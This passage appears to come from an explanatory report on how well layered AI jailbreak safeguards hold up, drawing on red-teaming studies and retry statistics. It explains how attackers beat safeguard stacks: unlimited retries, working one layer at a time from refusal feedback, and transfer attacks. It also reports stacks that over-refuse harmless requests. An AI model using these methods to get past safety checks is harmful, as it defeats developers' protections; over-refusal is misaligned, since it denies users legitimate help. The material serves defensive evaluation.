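The seven safeguards included a guard model that checks requests and answers, two probes at different depths in the protected model, and two simple filters, one for improbable text and one for odd strings of characters. The other two change how the model responds instead of blocking anything. One is a standing instruction that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests. The other is a voting scheme that sends the model several slightly garbled copies of each request and goes with the majority response.

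Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "do safeguards fail together?" can mean three different things:

- Are the same behaviors vulnerable? To find out, they attacked each safeguard separately and compared which behaviors got through.
- Do two safeguards miss the same prompt? This requires giving both of them identical prompts.
- What gets through the assembled stack? This requires attacking all the safeguards at once.

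The answers can differ. For the same behavior, one wording may get past one safeguard and a different wording past another, while neither gets past both. The formula that turns φ into joint leakage assumes that both layers see the same input, so it applies only to the second question.

#### The same behaviors

The six safeguards other than the guard model form fifteen pairs, with an average φ of 0.585. Alotaibi and Ahmed found similar agreement, φ = 0.62, between separate runs of the same search against the model with no safeguards at all. Some behaviors are easier to get out of this model than others, so any two sets of results will look alike, and the average of 0.585 is not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

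No pair of safeguards exceeded the 0.62 by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise. The experiment therefore can't show whether the overlap comes from the safeguards or existed before anyone installed them, and it doesn't establish that the safeguards are independent. Any study that reports φ without such a control has the same problem.

#### The same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The filter for improbable text and one of the probes blocked none of them, so their misses matched perfectly and φ was 1. This is not evidence of shared blind spots, because two safeguards that never block anything will always agree. The other filter blocked 7 prompts and the other probe 30, so four of the seven safeguards blocked almost none of the prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

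The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt from an older kind of attack that adds strange-looking text to a request. It caught none of this attacker's prompts, which were fluent.

#### The assembled stack

The attack success rate against the unprotected model was 74%. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted a stack's leakage from its parts by counting the behaviors that got past every safeguard in the stack when they attacked each one separately.

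| Stack | Measured | Predicted from the parts | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Four different pairs | 66–76% | 59–67% | 65–73% |

The six-layer stack was better than its best member but leaked more than predicted. None of the four pairs beat its stronger member.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to safeguards interfering with each other, but chance could explain much of it. The prediction counts a behavior only if six separate searches all succeed, and any of them can fail through bad luck. If two searches of the unprotected model each succeed 74% of the time and their results correlate at φ = 0.62, both succeed on only 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 67%, of behaviors, even though no safeguard is present. The prediction for three of the four pairs is almost exactly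 the same. Their advice to attack the assembled stack is sound either way, since a prediction from separate attacks comes out too low.

Multiplying the six members' success rates would be a worse mistake. Each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so the product, 14%, counts them six times.

The tests of pairs also don't show what happens when two effective safeguards are combined. Of the six safeguards other than the guard model, only the voting scheme clearly lowered attack success, from 74% to 65%. Three of the four pairs combined two safeguards that had no measurable effect on their own, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

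#### A second kind of attacker

The guard model stopped nearly all attacks from one search but made almost no difference to another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's first search, which made 720 attempts per behavior, it cut attack success from 74% to 3% and seemed to be the only safeguard worth having. In their second search, another language model wrote the attempts, about 24 per behavior. This search succeeded only 22% of the time against the unprotected model, and 19% of the time with the guard model in place.

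The standing instruction did the reverse. It had no effect on the first attacker, who succeeded 75% of the time, but it cut the second attacker's success rate from 22% to 7%. These two safeguards seem to complement each other, as in the more hopeful version of the theory of coincident failures. They may still share a weakness that a third attack method would expose.

An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so 19% is a better estimate of the guard model's leakage than 3%. A developer who had tested with only the first method would have greatly underestimated the leakage.

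#### Why strong safeguards are hard to study

On Llama 2, the first search succeeded against the unprotected model only 15% of the time. With so few successes, the control value of φ varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between repetitions, so comparisons with it meant little. Luo and Han had the same problem with the best commercial models because attack success in their trial runs was close to zero. Measuring overlap takes many failures, so it is hardest to measure for the safeguards that matter most. The Vicuna results show what can go wrong in a stack, but current commercial safeguards could overlap more or less than those tested on Vicuna.

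### Are the safeguards alike, or are some attacks just hard?

Two safeguards can miss the same attack because they work the same way, or because the attack is hard for any safeguard to catch. The same share of attacks gets through in both cases, but the remedy differs. If the safeguards are too similar, adding a different kind should help. If some attacks are hard for any safeguard to catch, a new one will probably often miss them too, and the developer may do better to improve the model's own refusals.

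Researchers have tried to separate the two causes, with inconsistent results. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often each behavior got through with no safeguards. Taking this into account reduced the average φ by 71% on Vicuna, from 0.585 to 0.171, but by only 34% on Llama 2. Yang measured difficulty by how many other checks missed the same action. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the extra joint misses by pairs of judges, depending on which other checks Yang used and whether a request for human review counted as a miss.

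*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a much lower figure in a different setting. Nine AI models from seven developers answered questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average φ of 0.39, and Kohli calculated that the nine were worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Question difficulty, measured by how much 100 people had disagreed about each question, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's lost accuracy on the main set of questions.

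These percentages measure slightly different things, but part of the disagreement probably comes from how difficulty is defined. The questions that divide people may not be the ones that AI models get wrong. If a question counts as difficult when other AI models also get it wrong, then a shared weakness that they picked up from similar training data also counts as difficulty. Neither Yang's data nor Alotaibi and Ahmed's can separate shared weaknesses from difficulty.

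### Safeguards that use different information

The most encouraging result for a commercial system comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that a probe and two separate classifiers gave to about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe agreed with a classifier less than the two classifiers agreed with each other, even though all three had learned from similar data. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's let fewer attacks through than using either alone or averaging the two classifiers' scores.

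A probable reason is that a classifier processes only the text, while a probe measures what happens inside the protected model as it writes. However, the test used recorded attacks, so no attacker was adapting to the combination.

A probe that reads the protected model's internal activity may also repeat that model's mistakes. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) studied this in 15 open models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They read each model's internal activity just after it finished reading the request and again just before it began to reply.

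The later reading detected more, catching 44% of harmful requests, while the model's own refusals caught 32% at the same rate of false alarms. But the improvement closely followed the model's decision about whether to refuse. Part of it came from refusals in unusual words that the automatic scoring had counted as compliance. A monitor of this kind can catch a request that the model almost refused, but it's little use against requests the model is entirely willing to answer, which are the ones a second layer is meant to catch.

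The earlier reading was largely independent of the model's refusals, but it performed poorly on reworded requests. In every model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than the original monitor of this type. Mishra and colleagues also cite Karne (2026), who found that guard models and internal monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones.

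This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. Anthropic's probe keeps running while the model writes its answer, and Cunningham and colleagues compared it with other classifiers, not with the model's refusals. A probe could complement a classifier well and still overlap with refusal training.

Different detectors can also be good at different attacks. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system will read. One small classifier missed none of the attacks involving tools but 36% of those in the hardest category, where the instructions were well hidden. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, missed 21% of the attacks involving tools and 14% of those in the hardest category.

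Zhang and colleagues built a system that predicts which detectors will be reliable for each input and uses those. It missed 6.3% of attacks overall, compared with 11.8% for GPT-4o alone, but it let through 93% of harmless inputs instead of 98%. The test again used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who learned how the system chooses its detectors might be able to steer an attack toward a weak one.

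### What a whole stack costs in false refusals

Overlap has one advantage. Safeguards that make the same mistakes also tend to refuse the same harmless requests, so an extra layer annoys fewer additional customers. A safeguard that differs from the others may catch attacks they miss, but it may also refuse harmless requests they would have allowed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals on 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. The model refused 8% of them with no safeguards. With a single safeguard, the rate ranged from 8% for the two simple filters to 39% for the standing instruction. Sixty percent of the requests were refused by at least one of the seven setups, compared with the 81% expected if refusals were independent, so the setups tended to refuse the same harmless requests.

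When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards together, however, the stack refused 83% of the requests, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. The test involved no search and gave the same result in all three repetitions, so luck in the search can't explain the gap. The likely cause is the combination of the two safeguards that change how the model responds. The standing instruction makes the model more cautious, the voting scheme garbles the request, and a cautious model refuses garbled requests that it would otherwise have answered. The stack also refused all but two of a separate set of 400 harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

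Llama 2 was worse still. None of 300 attacks got through its seven-layer stack, but the stack also refused all 500 harmless requests.

These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because the requests were chosen to look suspicious. A probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed set to block about 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. On a similar test with 250 borderline requests, Luo and Han's largest stack refused about 8% on the two newer models. A stack can therefore refuse a much smaller share of harmless requests than the one around Vicuna did, but a developer has to run the whole stack on harmless requests to measure that share.

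## What does unlimited retrying do to the odds?

A persistent attacker can make far more attempts than the researchers in the previous section did, and with enough attempts even a tiny leakage rate can make success nearly certain. How quickly this happens depends on whether some requests are harder to break than others and on what the attacker learns from each refusal.

### The retry formula

If attempts are independent and each gets through the stack with probability q, all N of them fail with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

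1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

This is the formula for firing several interceptors at one warhead, with q in place of the kill probability. Here, though, repetition helps the attacker instead of the defender.

The three-layer stack in the running example has q = 0.1%. An attacker has about a 10% chance of success within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and more than 99.99% within 10,000. When q is small, the attacker needs about 1/q attempts on average, 0.7/q for an even chance and 3/q for a 95% chance.

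At the pace of Anthropic's testers, nearly two attempts a minute, 1,000 attempts take about nine hours. If the developer cut q to 0.01%, reaching the same 63% chance of success would take about 88 hours, or eleven working days. The delay is substantial, but the attacker eventually succeeds as long as q stays above zero and nothing stops the attempts.

Repetition can work even if the attacker never changes the request, because a language model's answers vary at random. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, the older open model from the previous section. It complied with none of them when asked once, but when they sent each request 100 times in the same words, half of the requests produced at least one answer that an AI evaluator counted as harmful.

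A cruder evaluator, which only checked for refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes, though some were incoherent or off topic. The retry formula applies to an evaluator's mistakes too. If an evaluator wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it will report a false success for 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. Measuring success rates over many attempts therefore requires a more accurate evaluator than measuring single-attempt rates.

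The formula assumes that q is fixed and that attempts are independent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it may not hold when requests differ in difficulty or attackers adapt.

### When some requests are harder than others

Suppose that 10% of harmful requests have q = 1% and the other 90% have q = 0.001%. The average is still about 0.1%, so a developer who tried each request once would measure the same leakage as in the running example. Retrying, however, would produce very different results.

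| Attempts at each request | Requests broken if all have the average q | Requests broken with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 11% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 67% |

After 500 attempts at each request, the attacker has broken nearly all of the easy tenth. Further progress depends on the hard requests, and the attacker needs about 69,000 attempts at a given one to have an even chance of breaking it.

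Putting an average q into the retry formula therefore overstates how many requests an attacker will break. Published figures such as Gray Swan's are averages over many attacks. If every attempt had the same chance, its 1.4% for chemical weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra would imply an even chance of success after about 50 attempts. But if the average came from a few attacks that often work and many that almost never do, most of those 50 attempts would have almost no chance of working.

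In the theory of coincident failures, variation in difficulty hurt the defender by making layers miss the same attacks. Here it helps, because some requests stay blocked through many attempts. But this protects the public only if the dangerous requests are the hard ones. If the easy tenth includes the most harmful requests, the 89% still blocked after 1,000 attempts shouldn't reassure a developer much.

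### Why the curves look like power laws

Real requests have a range of difficulties, not just two. Suppose the chance of success per attempt, q, is 10% for half of the requests, 1% for a quarter, 0.1% for an eighth, and so on, with each group half the size of the last and ten times as hard. Each tenfold increase in attempts then roughly halves the share of requests still unbroken, from 65% after 10 attempts at each to 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000.

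A curve with this property is a power law. The unbroken share is proportional to N⁻ᵇ, where the exponent b is about 0.3 here. The chance that any single request stays unbroken, (1 − q)ᴺ, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Researchers who measured success over whole sets of requests repeatedly found power laws, and it wasn't obvious why.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the power law by the variation across requests in q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. After N attempts, the attacker has probably broken the requests with q well above 1/N, but probably not those with q well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with q below 1/N, and for large N it depends almost entirely on how many requests have a very small q. The paper proves, under mild conditions, that the average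 unbroken share follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests near q = 0 is proportional to qᵇ⁻¹.

In records of repeated attacks with 159 harmful requests on several AI models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, individual requests followed the retry formula, and the average over all of them followed a power law. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was the exception to the power law. Every request to it succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline, and the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than a power law.

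### Forecasting thousands of attempts from a hundred

Making thousands of attempts at every request in a test set is expensive, so developers would like to forecast the result from a smaller test. Measuring each request's success rate over, say, 100 attempts and putting it into the retry formula underestimates the risk for hard requests. If a request has q = 0.1%, all 100 attempts will probably fail, and the formula will then predict that no number of retries can succeed.

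Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that q varies across requests according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. If U(N) is the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, then for large N:

U(N) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N⁻ᵅ

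Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The exponent α reflects how many requests are very hard, and the larger it is, the faster the remaining requests fall. A tester who has already measured the unbroken share after n attempts can avoid the term in brackets:

U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)ᵅ

If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should be unbroken after 1,000.

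Feng and colleagues tested the Beta forecast on twelve combinations of three automated attack methods, two models and two evaluators. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The Beta forecast was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case, the attack succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, while the Beta forecast was 89% and the obvious method gave 77%. A developer who used the obvious method would have expected 23% of requests to withstand the attack, more than three times the actual 7%.

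They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other method. A test that allows only one attempt can therefore lead a developer to defend against the wrong attack.

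### Where the forecasts disagree

Under the Beta account, the exponent stays fixed at large N. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that it keeps rising. In this account, q is roughly log-normal across requests, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are rarer under a log-normal distribution than under a Beta distribution, so an attacker who keeps trying runs out of them sooner.

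Biroli's fitted values for one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correspond to a median q of about 1.2%, where one standard deviation is a factor of about six. Under the log-normal formula, 37% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts, and the local exponent at that point is about 0.5. The Beta account would keep the exponent at 0.5 from there on, which gives a second forecast to compare with the log-normal one.

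| Attempts at each request | Unbroken if the exponent stays at 0.5 | Unbroken under the log-normal account |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 0.4% |

Under the log-normal account, the exponent rises to about 1.0 at 1,000 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. The two forecasts are fairly close at 1,000 attempts but differ by a factor of nine at 10,000. A developer who relies on the fixed exponent would overestimate the remaining protection.

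Biroli fitted both accounts to results from up to 100 attempts on two small open models, then compared their forecasts with the results of up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests. The log-normal forecast of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta forecast by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 2.0 on the other. On the smaller model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. This is consistent with the Beta account's good results at 1,000 attempts in Feng and colleagues' tests, since the accounts differ most at higher attempt counts.

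The evidence favors the log-normal account for very long attacks, but it comes from small open models with no filters around them. The main evaluator also overcounted harmful answers. When people checked one model's answers, only 14% of those the main evaluator had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter evaluator. The log-normal forecast remained more accurate with the stricter evaluator, so the finding about the shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the absolute success rates.

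Measured curves can also be misleading at large N. Any test set has a hardest request, and once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the curve follows that request's exponential decline. Some researchers had reported that power laws turn into exponentials at large N. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in the test, because the change came later in larger sets.

Both accounts assume that every request has some chance of breaking. With the stricter evaluator, up to 43 of the 400 requests never broke. Their q could be too small to measure, or that attack method might never work on them. If it never works on them, the curve would flatten instead of continuing to fall. We can't distinguish between these possibilities using results from 10,000 attempts.

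### When the attacker can see which layer refused

The retry formula assumes that attempts are independent. In practice they can be linked, in ways that help either the defender or the attacker. A filter will usually give the same verdict on the same text, so an attacker gains little at that layer by resending a blocked request unchanged. But an attacker who learns from refusals can improve later attempts, and the formula then understates the attacker's chance of success.

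Attackers benefit most from learning which layer refused. In the running example, an attacker who sees only "refused" has to get past all three layers at once by luck, which takes 1,000 attempts on average (1/0.001). If the attacker can tell which layer refused, and can keep what worked on one layer while working on the next, each layer takes 10 attempts on average, for a total of about 30.

A combination lock works the same way. Three dials with ten digits each have 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can set the dials one at a time in at most 30 tries.

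If m layers let through fractions L1, L2, …, Lm of attempts, blind search takes an average of 1/(L1 × L2 × … × Lm) attempts, while working layer by layer takes 1/L1 + 1/L2 + … + 1/Lm. With three layers that each let through 10% of attempts, adding a fourth like them would raise the average for blind search from 1,000 attempts to 10,000, but the average for working layer by layer only from 30 to 40.

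The figure of 30 assumes that a solution for one layer always keeps working when the attacker changes something else. If each earlier solution survives a change only half the time, the first layer still takes 10 attempts, but the second takes 20 and the third 40, for a total of 70. If earlier solutions survive only a tenth of the time, the total is 1,110, and working layer by layer is no better than blind search. The protection gained from an additional layer therefore depends partly on how often a change that gets past one layer undoes the solution to another.

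### Shoot-look-shoot

Missile defenders have a similar advantage. In a barrage, the defense fires all its interceptors at a warhead at nearly the same time. In shoot-look-shoot, it fires, checks whether the warhead survived, and fires again only if it did.

Checking whether the first shot hit before firing a second saves interceptors. Against ten warheads, when each interceptor has a 0.8 probability of a kill, a barrage of two shots at each warhead uses 20 interceptors and leaves each warhead a 4% chance of surviving. Shoot-look-shoot, which fires a second time only at warheads that survived the first shot, gives the same 4% chance with an average of 12 interceptors, ten in the first round and two in the second.

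The saving depends on the defense being able to tell reliably whether its first shots hit, and having enough time to fire again. Wilkening calculated that waiting to fire again would shrink the area each site could defend, so covering the continental United States would take four to nine sites instead of one. Decoys reduce the saving further. If the interceptors destroy few of the decoys they are fired at, most of the apparent targets remain after the first shots, and the defense has to shoot at them again. Wilkening concluded that shoot-look-shoot probably wasn't worth the cost for a small national defense.

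With AI safeguards, the attacker gets the second look, since each refusal quickly and reliably shows that the attempt failed. The attacker can also save much more than the missile defender, going from 1,000 attempts to 30 in the example, because the look lets the attacker solve the layers one at a time.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reported that, in tests, a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time against a stack of safeguards that had held a standard attack to 0%.

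### What hiding the blocking layer would change

The 71% result depended on the attacker knowing which layer had blocked each failed attempt. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to hide this by making every refusal look the same and take the same time.

Hiding which layer refused an attempt doesn't change q, so it doesn't slow an attacker who was already searching blindly. In the example, it raises the number of attempts a learning attacker needs from about 30 back toward 1,000. Partial hiding helps less. If the attacker can recognize a refusal by the first layer but can't tell the other two apart, they need 10 attempts to get past the first and 100 to get past the other two together, for a total of 110.

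The benefit also depends on how independent the layers are. With the 1% shared weakness from the running example, q is 1.1%, and blind search takes about 91 attempts. Hiding which layer refused then makes the attack take three times as many attempts, compared with more than thirty times as many if the layers are independent.

Hiding which filter blocked a request also has practical limits. When an answer filter cuts off a reply that has already begun to appear, the user can tell that the request got past the request filter. The developer could avoid this by holding back each answer until the check is complete, but then every customer would wait longer. Identical refusals also make it harder for honest customers to work out what went wrong.

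An attacker may not need feedback from the real target either. McKenzie and colleagues measured a 33% success rate when the attacker prepared on another system and could not see inside the target. They therefore also recommend keeping the filters in commercial systems separate from publicly available models. The test stack was probably weaker than a commercial one because it used smaller models and less specialized training, but it was allowed to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial product could.

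### Successes that come early

In one large test of recent models, earlier attempts succeeded more often than later ones, which suggests that attackers don't always learn a lot from refusals. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, counted when successes occurred in automated attacks that ran for at most three steps. The first step accounted for 247 of 477 successes against Anthropic's Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1.

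That is slightly more than half in both cases. If the chance of success had been the same at every step, about a third of the successes would have come at each one, because only a small share of the attacks succeeded at all. We would expect successes to be concentrated early if the requests varied in difficulty, since the easy ones would succeed at once and the hard ones would remain. This suggests that within these short runs, differences in difficulty mattered more than anything the attacker learned.

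The result is less informative about a persistent attacker. Three steps may be too few for learning to help, and the tests didn't include the filters and account monitoring that surround a commercial model. When most successes come early, the average success rate per step falls as a run gets longer. The requests that the model still refuses after the first few steps may be the ones a determined attacker most wants answered, so the falling average could mislead a developer into dismissing long attacks.

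### Some prompt always gets through

A developer cannot bring q all the way to zero by adding rules and filters. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every prohibited prompt. The proof, which appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts the incompleteness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

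Vassilev treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that can confirm a statement about a prompt only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then goes as follows:

- There are infinitely many prohibited prompts, because a prompt can always be made longer and stay prohibited.
- For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many prohibited prompts, it is true that no program that short can output them.
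- Suppose the checker could verify this fact for one such prompt. Then someone could write a program that tries every prompt and every proof in turn, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms it.
- That program consists of a fixed set of instructions plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program is shorter than n, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction.

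The checker therefore can't verify every truth about prohibited prompts, and Vassilev concludes that some of these prompts will get past it. The conclusion applies to guardrails that block only what they can verify. A stack could stop every prohibited prompt by refusing all prompts, but then nobody could use the product.

Real models limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a developer could in principle check them all. Vassilev notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to do so, and extends the theorem to models with limited prompt length.

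The theorem shows that working prompts exist, but it gives attackers no method for finding them and does not establish how much effort the search takes. It applies equally to a stack that lets through one attempt in ten and one that lets through one in a trillion. At the pace of Anthropic's testers, attackers would get through the first in about five minutes and the second in about a million years. In the retry formula, q depends on how likely a particular attacker is to find a working prompt, and the theorem sets no minimum for that probability.

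NIST therefore presents the proof as a reason to keep finding and fixing weaknesses, not to give up on guardrails. Vassilev describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". The theorem applies to all current models, but judging by FAR.AI's results, some are much closer to that goal than others.

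## How have deployed safeguards held up under long testing?

The best-defended commercial models have become much harder to break, but skilled testers with enough time have usually broken them. Anthropic has published the most detailed record of such testing. It paid outsiders to attack four versions of its classifiers and counted their queries and successes. The newer versions did better, but serious breaks were so rare in every test that chance could explain much of the difference.

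### The newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offers mainly to vetted organizations, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When Fable's classifiers block a request, a less capable model answers instead.

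Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the block counts can't confirm this, because some of the requests that are no longer blocked could be harmful.

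Anthropic had plenty of room to block fewer harmless requests. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless but close to the limit of what it allows, and calls this band the safety margin. Anthropic wrote that it had made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A better classifier can work with a narrower margin, but narrowing it without improving the classifier would let more attacks through.

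Anthropic's latest statement about actual breaks is in the system card for Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level of a scale from 0 to 4 that Anthropic has proposed for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on capability, scope and ease of use, as in the Frontier Model Forum's proposal, and also on how easy the jailbreak is to find. Each level is several times as serious as the one below, so a model with no critical jailbreaks could still have some that matter. A jailbreak's level can also fall without any fix, because severity is measured relative to the tools that attackers already have.

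According to the same card, however, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Whether more harmful answers reach Fable's users depends on how many of these failures the classifiers catch. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, an outside study, tested Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 with hundreds of thousands of automated attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests. All three models resisted most of the attacks. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five AI judges agreed.

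The best outside figures for OpenAI's and Google's newest models are the Gray Swan rates given earlier, 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI also runs its own jailbreak tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers static tests, which replay a fixed set of attacks, and multi-turn tests, which continue an attack over several messages. The multi-turn tests are closer to what a persistent attacker does.

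The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the cybersecurity safeguards turned off, so the test measured how much a successful jailbreak might help an attacker, not how likely one is. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models found a way into a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately included one. A developer can accept less leakage when a model can do more without its safeguards.

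### How Anthropic's classifiers changed

In 2025, Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on artificial examples that Anthropic generates from a constitution, a written set of rules about what counts as harmful. The classifiers in these tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The original design had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past both because neither saw the whole conversation, and an answer may look harmless without the request that prompted it. They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier that reads the request and answer together. They could have kept an answer-only classifier as a second layer, but left it out for simplicity.

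The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair because a larger model now had to read every answer. The next version was a cascade, in which a first-stage classifier about a third the size of the full one read everything and passed on roughly 10% of traffic to it. A false alarm at the first stage uses only a little extra computing, since the second stage can still clear the conversation, whereas firing at a decoy uses up an interceptor. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut running costs by a factor of 5.4.

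Most of the remaining computation came from the small classifier. For every 100 conversations, it did the equivalent of 33 full checks, while the large one did 10. So Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reuses calculations the protected model has already made. They estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations for each token, or word fragment. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

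In the test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe alone let through about 1.4%, almost as few as the larger separate classifier. The final system therefore uses the probe's score to help decide whether to block an answer, as well as to choose which exchanges get a second check. It gives the probe's score 55% of the weight and the classifier's 45%, so when the probe's score is only mildly high, the classifier's must be higher for the system to block the answer. This shared decision is another reason to count the two as one layer.

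### What the testers found

Anthropic tested each version with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to all eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on at least six questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from an unprotected model. A full universal jailbreak had to work on all eight.

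| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Computing cost, compared with the old pair | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10–32) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1–32) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9–21) | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

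The old pair in the table refused less traffic than the 0.38% given earlier because it is Anthropic's newer build of the 2025 design.

Testing found one serious vulnerability per 113,000 queries in the exchange classifier and one per 53,000 in the old pair. A single attack is much more likely than that to get a harmful answer. The probe alone, for example, let through about one recorded attack in 70. The rates differ because getting one harmful answer is far easier than finding a method that works on six questions.

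The exchange classifier seems to have halved the leakage, but that estimate is based on only two vulnerabilities. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives a 95% interval of about 0.001 to 0.032 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, or between one in 930,000 queries and one in 31,000. The interval for the old pair, 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand, lies almost entirely inside that range. If the two systems leaked at the same rate, the exchange classifier would still do this well or better about a quarter of the time.

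The final system's result could also be due to chance. If the system were no harder to break than the old pair, a result at least this good would still occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If nothing had improved, a difference this favorable would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to break, but these results aren't enough to rank them against each other.

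Even these calculations rest on somewhat generous assumptions. A tester who finds one weakness may soon find a similar one, so the discoveries may not be independent. Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving the testers sample questions with grading guides. The classifiers were protecting different Claude models too, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference to their comparison of the old pair with the exchange classifier.

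The savings are much more certain. The final system costs less than 1/28 as much to run as the old pair. It also refuses less of the ordinary traffic, so its low vulnerability rate didn't come from blocking more customer requests.

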